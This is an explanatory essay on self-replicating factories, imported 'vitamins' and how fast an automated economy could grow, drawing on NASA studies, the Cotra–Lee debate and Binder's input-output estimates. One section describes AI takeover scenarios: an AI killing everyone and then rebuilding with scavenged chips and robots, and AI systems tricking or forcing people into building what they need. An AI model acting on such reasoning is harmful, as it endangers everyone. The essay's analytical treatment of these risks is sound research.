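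## Self-replicating factories and what they must still import

People can't stop an AI system by refusing to deal with it if it needs no workers or purchased parts. To reach that point, it would need an industry that makes everything it uses and can build more of itself. Mathematicians and engineers worked on this idea long before language models existed, and their designs give some indication of which purchased parts are hardest to do without.

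### A machine with a tape

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could build a copy of itself. Some people thought this was logically impossible because the machine would need a description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes John von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself. He imagined a machine with an arm in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine reads from a tape which part it needs next, picks one up, checks it, throws it back if it is wrong, and joins the right ones together. When the new body is finished, the machine copies its own tape onto the blank tape of its offspring and switches the offspring on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine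 first follows it as instructions and then copies it as a string of symbols without interpreting them. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. Von Neumann also proved that a version of this design works on a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours.

The proof resolves the logical objection but not the practical one, because the sea supplies finished parts. In the argument about AI and culture, the tape corresponds to text, and the sea corresponds to most of the rest of what a society hands down. NASA gives the example of a robot that could "reproduce" very easily because it only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Its team therefore proposed to develop replicators in steps. The first would assemble copies of itself from ready-made modules, a later one would get only metal bars and sheets, and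 the last would start from soil and ore.

### The arithmetic of imports

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make itself. Engineers call whatever it must import "vitamins", after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but can't make. NASA cites earlier studies of manufacturing in space that put closure at 90 to 96 percent by weight, with microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments among the likely vitamins. Those studies looked at factories that make other products, so the figures are only a rough guide to a factory that copies itself.

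At 96 percent closure, each tonne of new plant needs 40 kg from outside. The amount a factory can add is its supply of imports divided by the share it has to import, so one tonne of imports a year allows at most 1 / 0.04 = 25 tonnes of new plant a year. Suppose that a 25-tonne factory could build its own weight in new equipment every year if it had all the vitamins it wanted:

| Year | Plant with unlimited imports (tonnes) | Imports needed that year (tonnes) | Plant with one tonne of imports a year (tonnes) |
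|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 75 |
| 5 | 800 | 16 | 150 |
| 10 | 25,600 | 512 | 275 |

With a fixed supply of imports, growth is exponential for the first year and linear after that. If machines also wear out after 20 years, the plant in the last column stops growing at 500 tonnes, because all 25 tonnes it builds each year then go to replacing old machines. Raising closure to 99 percent allows 100 tonnes of new plant a year, but growth is still linear. Growth stays exponential only with full closure or a supply of imports that grows as fast as the factory.

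Reaching full closure is hard because each machine that fills a gap needs parts of its own. NASA's team reasoned that the list of parts converges if making each kind requires, on average, less than one new kind, and never ends if it requires more than one. If the average is 0.8, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000 kinds. At 0.95 it ends up with 20,000. The team was confident that the list is finite, since the world economy is a finite set of machines that, with people to run them, makes all its own machines. It did not know how small a self-sufficient set could be.

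### A seed on the Moon

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the leaders of NASA's 1980 summer study wanted to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but the head of NASA, Robert Frosch, insisted on it, and four members broke away to form their own group. One attraction of self-replication was speed. An earlier NASA workshop had estimated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, while machinery that copied itself would need less than 20.

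The best-known design from the study is a 100-tonne "seed" that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs and strip-mine more soil around the edge. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The disc would grow outwards as the factory built more of itself.

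NASA assumed, rather than calculated, that the seed would make its own weight in equipment in one working year. It counted this as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar nights. At that rate, one seed would become 512 in 20 calendar years, with a combined output of 51,200 tonnes a year. When the team added up the equipment such a seed would need, it got a total of 63 to 146 tonnes, requiring 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power.

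The team also calculated that a factory using only 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of product. A factory using all 84 elements in American industry would need almost 3,000 kg, because some of them are very rare on the Moon. Either factory could get more than 90 percent of its materials from 14 kg of soil or less per kilogram of product. Most of the effort would therefore go into the last few percent, which the team thought might be cheaper to import. A later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), concludes that a designer can achieve closure only by using few kinds of material, part and manufacturing process.

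The 1980 team intended the factory to make its own electronics as well, and allowed about three tonnes for the equipment. This now looks very optimistic, since a single EUV machine weighs more than the whole seed, although a lunar factory could presumably use much cruder chips. The team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle but that partial closure was more practical in the near term. NASA's next leadership declined to fund the project.

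### Chips last

A group of mostly NASA engineers revived the idea with better robots and 3D printers. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argue in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that a seed factory can start smaller, before it is able to copy itself, and import much of what it needs, then improve with each generation until it needs no imports.

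The first shipment to the Moon would weigh about 7.7 tonnes. It would include excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would control remotely. Because the refinery could make only poor alloys, the second generation of machines would weigh 2.5 times as much as the first and work less well. Metzger and colleagues compare these heavier machines to those of the 1700s. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 percent in the third generation to 95 percent in the fourth, 99 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the sixth. Chips would be the last electronics made there, on lithography machines that contained chips from Earth.

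In the slower version of the plan, rockets land 12 tonnes in total and the industry weighs 156 tonnes after about 20 years. In the faster version, they land 41 tonnes and the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes. If chips were never made on the Moon, the weight of imports would grow exponentially along with the industry, as in the table above. Metzger and colleagues expect that even tiny chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

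The speed of the plan depends on how long the printers take to make the parts for each set of machines. At the assumed 0.5 kg an hour, eight printers running 70 percent of the time would make about 24 tonnes of parts a year. They could copy the first set of machines in about four months, or make the heavier second set in nine or ten. Printers on sale at the time managed only 0.1 to 0.15 kg an hour, and at that speed a generation of machines could take as long as ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts instead.

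The plan's weak point is the electronics. Metzger and colleagues chose the percentages as targets, so the model shows the benefits of closure but not whether anyone could achieve it. They admit that the model is very rough, and they assume that robots will eventually build lithography machines as easily as people do. Even people find this difficult, as China's attempts to copy ASML's machines show. The plan allows for cruder chips, which would help a great deal. Engineers on Earth would design the machines for the early generations, and workers on Earth would steer the robots, so these generations would depend on people for knowledge and skill as well as chips.

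### Machines that already make their own parts

The RepRap is the best-known attempt to build a self-replicating machine on Earth. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started the project in the 2000s and gave the designs away. A RepRap is a desktop 3D printer that prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. It can't make its motors, circuit boards, metal rods, bearings or heated nozzle, and it doesn't make the plastic it prints with. A person has to buy these and put the new printer together.

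The RepRap design still spread widely because the missing parts are cheap and anyone can order them. Partial closure is often enough inside a working economy. But the printers multiplied because hobbyists wanted more of them, and they could not have kept multiplying if the hobbyists had lost interest.

Factories have automated assembly more than supply. Some can run whole shifts with nobody on the production floor, and some use robots to build robots. But people still deliver materials, set up machines for new products, clear jams and make repairs. The factories also buy motors, chips and steel from other companies that employ people.

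### When the import is people

The world economy already has full closure, but only with people in it. Ajeya Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing every human worker from any major sector would cut its output by 100 percent, as it would have done a thousand years ago. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers far more productive, but without farmers they would sit idle. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could keep a sector going, however badly.

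Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that can adequately run everything AI systems depend on, including mines, power stations, chip fabs and the robots that maintain them. If all humans died, the systems would have to keep their power on and repair what broke. They could add some copies at first by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build more power stations. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that self-sufficient AI might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

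Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has covered robotics for years, strongly disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, his median estimate is 50 years. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that it will happen within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never will.

One of their disagreements is about hands. Lee says dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it, because a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra thinks poor control software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful almost at once. Neither claims to know how good the hardware is. Cotra wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand, or whether nobody knows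 how to build one. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee puts more weight on repair. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Robots could repair each other, but they only get other work done if a repair takes less time than a robot works between breakdowns. If a robot works for a week before it breaks and another robot needs a day to fix it, the fleet spends about a seventh of its working time on repairs. If the repair takes a week, the fleet does nothing but repairs. This condition is similar to NASA's for parts, and the fleet must also make or import the spare parts.

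Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or more cheap, durable ones, because working technology often spreads slowly. Sidewalk robots that deliver lunches, for example, seemed ready to appear everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier, but they still haven't. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical limits would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. Since the wait for a large gas turbine today is longer than two years, her estimate depends on earlier AI systems having already automated much of the industry, which she expects.

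They also disagree about how many robots an AI civilisation would need. Cotra has millions in mind. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production annually, the total would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, so the larger target would take seven years longer to reach.

Lee's reason for a high number is that the remaining jobs are scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and work at the mine in Chile that supplies a material. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, while people keep the rest because hiring them is cheaper than building machines for rare tasks. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could learn the odd jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad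 training. That is a reasonable guess about learning, but it doesn't answer Lee's point about cost. A company that can hire a person for the last 1 percent may never automate it, so an economy could grow very rich without becoming self-sufficient.

Self-sufficient AI might also come without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that very capable systems could direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines, which could eventually copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria make all their own parts, so full closure is possible at that scale. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably find some way, but thinks that developing a new kind of technology could take decades. Nobody has built a machine of this kind, so there is little evidence for judging either view.

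### If every chip worker vanished

Lee also thinks that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra has two answers. The first is that AI systems would already have learned those skills, because companies would have trained them to do the profitable work that the Taiwanese engineers were doing. The second is that future systems might be so good at learning in general that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

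Lee's case resembles that of the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet furnaces without training and gained no lasting advantage from the furnaces. Rapidus is still struggling, even with IBM's help. But Lee's survivors would inherit complete working fabs, with the settings still stored in the machines, and could follow Intel's rule of copying everything without asking why. An estimate of decades seems plausible for the most advanced chips but too long for simple ones.

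Cotra's first answer is stronger than her second because it moves the know-how while the people who have it are still there to correct mistakes. It depends on chip companies wanting to automate those jobs, and Lee isn't sure they would gain much. He suspects machines already do most of the routine work in a fab, and people are there mainly to fix the machines. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained people seems to be an obstacle to building more fabs. The difficulty of finding installers in Arizona supports her. She also raised a harder problem for Cotra, that many suppliers further up the chain have much less to gain from automation than TSMC does.

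The second answer would be needed for anything that nobody had automated in advance. It is a claim about future systems, so the record of human teams can't refute it. But even a fast learner would have to wait for each batch of wafers.

### If everyone vanished

According to a post from AI Impacts, a superintelligent system that killed everybody at once, as some writers on AI risk imagine, would probably doom itself too in a world like today's. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI systems run on last about five to seven years, by the post's estimate, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, which relies heavily on knowledge in engineers' heads.

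The system might be able to learn all of this, but it couldn't be sure without trying. If it practised first, people would have a good chance of noticing, because running a fab or a power grid is much harder to hide than a bad intention. If it planned to rely on people instead, it would have to force or persuade a large and scattered group to help. A system that didn't care about its own survival might go ahead anyway, but the usual argument for why an AI would want to kill everyone assumes long-term goals, which would give it a reason to survive.

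A reader objected that the post overlooked obvious partial solutions because it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. Two commenters on another forum worked through some of them. One imagined that everybody had died, leaving a single AI as clever as von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, build more robots from scrap and repair each other. Solar cells last about 30 years, and the commenter thought GPUs would last for decades if robots kept them cool and clean. By then the growing population might have learned to make chips by a much simpler process than human industry uses. Electron-beam machines, for example, can draw finer patterns than EUV machines and are far easier to build. They are too slow for a company with customers, but a system with unlimited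 patience could run millions of them.

The other commenter had at first replied that grids would fail within days, robots would stop working within weeks or months, and AI systems might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. After noticing that the imagined AI had its own solar panels, the commenter agreed that it could rebuild, painfully and slowly.

The dead would leave behind an enormous stock of vitamins, which could support a lot of growth but would eventually run out, so the robots would have to reach full closure before the last chips failed. That would be about six years away on the post's estimate of GPU lifetimes and decades away on the commenter's, though unused chips might last longer than either. The start would be especially risky, because one accident could disable both robots. The commenters also assumed that the robots could do whatever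 a skilled person could, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. Rebuilding seems likely in the end if robots are that capable, but otherwise even plenty of time might not be enough.

The AI Impacts argument gives a system that plans ahead a good reason not to kill everyone before it can replace them, but no reason not to take over. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could gain control of the world and keep it while people still did essential physical work, and that they could trick or force some of those people into building whatever the systems needed to become self-sufficient.

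Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she would like someone to track that number as it falls. The number matters because a system that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who were willing, or could be forced, to help. Lee expects that AI systems could run a whole society, by giving people instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything. He thinks the systems would still need far more than a few thousand people at that point, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with being run this way.

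## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

NASA's team had to assume how fast its lunar factory could copy itself. Researchers can calculate a similar figure for industry on Earth from government records of what each industry buys and how much equipment it owns. Since 2025, several researchers have estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Most estimates are close to one doubling a year, whereas physical output now takes decades to double.

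### From purchases to a growth rate

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how many dollars of steel carmakers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that in 1945 Leontief predicted how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The newest detailed American table covers 2017, because these tables take years to compile. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

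Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which serves as material, machine and building. Making one unit a year uses up a units as inputs and requires a stock of v units as capital, of which a share d wears out each year. If people consume nothing, the year's output, x, has to cover the inputs, the replacements and the new capital needed to grow at rate g:

x = a × x + d × v × x + g × v × x

Dividing by x and rearranging gives

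g = (1 − a)/v − d

With a = 0.5, v = 0.8 and d = 0.07, g is 0.625 − 0.07 = 0.555 a year. Growth compounds continuously here, so the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g, or 1.25 years.

New capital also takes time to build. If it takes L years, the capital that starts work today came from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(g × L). The equation becomes

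(g + d) × e^(g × L) = (1 − a)/v

With a half-year delay, (g + d) × e^(g/2) must equal 0.625, so g falls to about 0.43 and doubling takes 1.6 years. The table gives solutions for other delays, and again for machines that produce twice as much.

| Building delay | Doubling time | Doubling time with machines twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 years | 0.6 years |
| Six months | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
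| Two years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Five years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |

Better machines cut the doubling time by more than half if there is no construction delay, but only by about a third if everything takes five years to build. An AI system that made factories more efficient would therefore shorten the doubling time much less if it couldn't also build them faster.

A real economy needs one such equation for each good:

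x(i) = Σⱼ [a(i,j) + d(i,j) + g × b(i,j)] × x(j)

For each unit that industry j produces in a year, a(i,j) is the amount of good i it uses up, d(i,j) is the amount it needs to replace worn-out capital, and b(i,j) is the amount it has to own as capital. The largest g that satisfies all the equations is the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, and only one mix of industries can sustain it.

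Suppose an economy makes only machinery and steel, and nothing wears out. Making a dollar of machinery a year uses up 50 cents of steel and requires 50 cents' worth of machines. Making a dollar of steel a year requires a dollar's worth of machines. If the economy makes $2 million of machinery and $1 million of steel a year, it needs $2 million worth of machines. It makes that much machinery every year, so g is 1 and the economy doubles in about eight months. If it instead made $1 million of machinery and $2 million of steel, it would need $2.5 million worth of machines but make $1 million worth a year, so its capital would grow at only 40 percent a year at first. Growth would speed up as it shifted investment to machinery.

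### The estimate for American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, solved these equations for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He kept the production methods of 2017 but assumed that robots and computers replaced the workers. If the replacements cost nothing, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, which doubles it in 1.1 years.

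Paying for the robots and computing slows growth only a little. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make and, by working almost around the clock, replaces about four people. At $30 an hour, it would earn back its cost in six weeks. Replacing a manual worker therefore takes about $7,500 of robot, on top of the roughly $3,300 of computing needed to replace any worker. Including these costs lowers the growth rate to 0.56 a year. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.33 and the economy takes 2.1 years to double.

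Running the machines nearly nonstop matters more, because the same equipment then produces more. Binder's figures for this still allow for maintenance and cooling.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Growth a year, machines used as today | Growth a year, machines run nearly nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Priced robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 |
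| Building delays | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The building delays are one month for equipment and six months for structures. On average, materials are tied up for about half of a construction project before the structure can be used, so a six-month delay corresponds to about a year of building, roughly what TSMC now needs for a fab. With all the adjustments, the economy doubles in about three years if machines are used as much as they are today, or 2.2 years if they run nearly nonstop.

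In the version with priced robots and computing, an economy growing at this speed would have machinery at 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today, and construction at almost 20 percent, compared with 5 percent. Binder did a coarser version of the calculation for 18 rich countries and found broadly similar rates, so the result doesn't seem to depend on conditions specific to the United States.

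### Ores, oil and consumption

Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would take about 0.02 off the yearly growth rate in total, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output in the calculation. Copper is probably the tightest metal. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would mine ore with about 0.25 percent copper, which would take about twice as much equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take a hundred or more times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring before ores get that poor.

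Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted roughly half of what is recoverable, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore modelled an economy that runs entirely on electricity. With costs projected for 2030 and machines running nearly nonstop, the growth rate would be 0.50 on nuclear power, or 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too high unless better or cheaper batteries make up for it.

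Consumption could slow growth more than a shortage of any metal. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to people. Another reader asked why production would keep doubling if people only want so many cars. Part of the answer, according to Binder's article, is that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

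Beyond that point he relies on competition. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, the one that does so will be producing more than twice as much after two years as the one that reinvests half. This is a good reason to expect rivals to save a lot, but it is a prediction about politics, and an actor without rivals would not have this reason to keep building.

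### Starting from today's industries

All of these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas the American economy makes too few machines and too little metal.

In Binder's simplest model of the transition, investors put a fixed share of national output into a robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 percent, which is about what the United States spends on equipment, structures and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 percent, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the robot-run sector itself doubles every year or so. But the model assumes that the sector grows at full speed from the first day, even when it is tiny. The lunar factory designs suggest that growing this fast while small is the hardest part, since a small industry can't make all its own parts.

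A more realistic model follows 71 industries and keeps people's consumption and foreign trade at today's levels. Machinery and metals double within months because the country starts with so little of them. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, grow slowest because power stations need so much equipment for what they produce, and every other industry needs power. With priced robots and computing and no building delays, utilities grow as follows:

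| Output of utilities | Machines used as today | Machines run nearly nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes less than two years in both cases, because by then most of the new investment goes to the right industries. Average building delays of a few months would lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. If building took a year and people saved only 30 percent of their income, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Binder thinks four to five years is most plausible.

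He also tested whether the planner could save time by scrapping buildings and machines that growth doesn't need. This saved a few months at most, even when he assumed almost all the material was reusable, because most of the stock is housing or in use. People in this model still consume as much as they do today, so an actor willing to cut their consumption could expand the economy faster.

### Two rougher estimates

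Forethought, which estimated the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers, also made two rough estimates of how long robots would take to double their number. For one, it compared the value American manufacturing added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with its stock of physical capital, $5.4 trillion. The published note gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, since one of TSMC's newest fabs costs over $20 billion, but the ratio is the same. It implies that factories take about two years to add as much value as their physical capital is worth. Forethought cuts this to a year or less, mainly because automated factories could run day and night and abundant AI could make them more productive.

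The ratio of 2.6 to 5.4 is 0.48, which corresponds to (1 − a)/v in the one-good formula. Subtracting 0.07 for wear gives a growth rate of 0.41 a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years, before any gain from longer hours. This estimate is still optimistic because it leaves out the capital of the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

The other estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would therefore pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because factories now spread their construction costs over perhaps ten years. An economy that doubled in a year would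 have to spread them over a single year. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to one or two years, then lowers it to about one year because it expects AI to replace the expensive engineers. It trusts this method less than the other.

Forethought credits Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of value and capital. The agreement between the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it comes from applying one idea to similar data. But it does show that the result doesn't depend on the details of Binder's 398 equations.

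Both Forethought and Binder expect growth to speed up later. Based on past cost reductions in other industries, Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an economy could reach a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. It could stop building offices and drivers' cabs, put up cheaper structures that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery. Binder acknowledges that the estimate of how much cheaper the structures could get is partly a guess by an AI model, Claude, with no measurements behind it.

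### Robots built by people

These estimates assume that machines already run everything. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) instead asked how fast robot production could expand if robots suddenly became very useful but human managers, engineers and workers were still in charge.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or publicity, so this trend may not last. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms, a much older product, and production of those has been doubling only about every eight years.

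Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars to see how much a surge in demand can speed up production. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year.

| Product | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
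| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

The study concludes that in the most comparable cases the yearly factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. A robot company can't order car factories to switch production, as governments could when they needed tanks in the Second World War. But a robot that could do most manual work might attract more money than any of these products. The study leaves out a less encouraging case, the Stinger missile, which was slow to return to production.

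Denain and Rivière found that the first part to run out would probably be precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. One common type of humanoid needs six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other machine used them. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But making reducers doesn't require a clean room or a machine like ASML's, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could make 10 to 30 times as many if demand surged.

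Making 10 million humanoids a year would also require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and new plants take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and more than 15 million unlikely.

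They assume that production will be about 200,000 robots a year when demand surges, so reaching 5 to 10 million a year would take four and a half to five and a half doublings in three years. That is faster than Binder's economy grows, but the two are compatible because robot makers would draw metal, power and machine tools from a much larger economy that was growing much more slowly. If one robot replaces four people, as Binder assumes, each year's production would then add the equivalent of 20 to 40 million manual workers. Reducers and factory space therefore seem unlikely to cause a long delay, if the robots work.

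### What the tables leave out

An input-output table records what a plant bought but not how skilled its workers were. Chinese steel plants that received Soviet training as well as Soviet machines made far more steel in the long run than plants that received only the machines, from similar purchases of coke and iron. Binder assumes that every new plant performs as well as an average American one from its first day. If new plants got a third less from their equipment, the doubling time in the one-good example would rise from 1.25 years to 2, which is still very fast growth by historical standards.

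The missing skill matters more when nobody can make an essential part. Even 398 industries are broad categories, and Zeiss's mirrors make up very little of their category's output compared with simpler goods. The category's measured output could therefore double while the supply of one indispensable product stayed the same. The transition model is even coarser. It has machinery output doubling within months, while GE Vernova plans to raise its production of gas turbines by half by 2030. The gap shows how much the model leaves for people to work out when they expand production.

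Binder also deliberately leaves queues out of his building delays. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he counts the roughly three months it takes to make a large transformer but not the years a customer may wait for one. This is right for an economy in steady growth, where suppliers expand as fast as their customers, but wrong for the first doubling, when the queues already exist.

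Binder uses tables going back to 1947 to show that an automated economy could grow faster with labour-intensive methods from the past. The tables list what a steelmaker bought in 1947 but not the skills of its workers, who have since retired or died. Someone would have to recover those skills, as NNSA did with Fogbank, a secret warhead material. This would probably be easier for bulk goods such as steel, but each process would take some trial and error.

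The biggest assumption is that the robots and the AI already work. Binder writes that current systems are not close to doing everything a person can, and that forecasts of slow growth are really forecasts that full automation won't happen. He assumes what Cotra and Lee disagree about, so his figures can't show which of them is right. Similarly, the forum writer Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

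Binder answers that if a few tasks resist automation, people could concentrate on them. If people have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and he expects machines to learn the remaining tasks by then. Lee's own expectation that machines will take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs would allow 20-fold to 100-fold growth. Binder's answer is good if the freed workers can do the remaining tasks, but weaker for work that takes years to learn, such as installing chipmaking equipment. TSMC was short of people for that work even though millions of Americans were looking for jobs.

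Some economists expect tasks that are hard to automate to matter far more. Charles Jones had earlier argued that a problem with one input can hold back the rest, and he and Christopher Tonetti study how such "weak links" limit growth in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Binder measures physical goods, and he accepts that services such as babysitting may stay expensive because people may want other people to do them. A country could double its steel and machinery every year while its GDP, which includes those services, grew much more slowly. Physical output is the better measure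 of who could build the most factories or weapons.

Binder argues that slow adoption would delay the explosion without preventing it. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he considers a few years of adoption negligible by comparison. He thinks regulation would eventually fail because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so some country would allow it and grow rich. But that country would still need ASML's machines, or copies of them, and governments opposed to automation could refuse to sell them, as they already do to China. That might delay the country by only a decade, but everyone else could use those years to catch up, negotiate or prepare.
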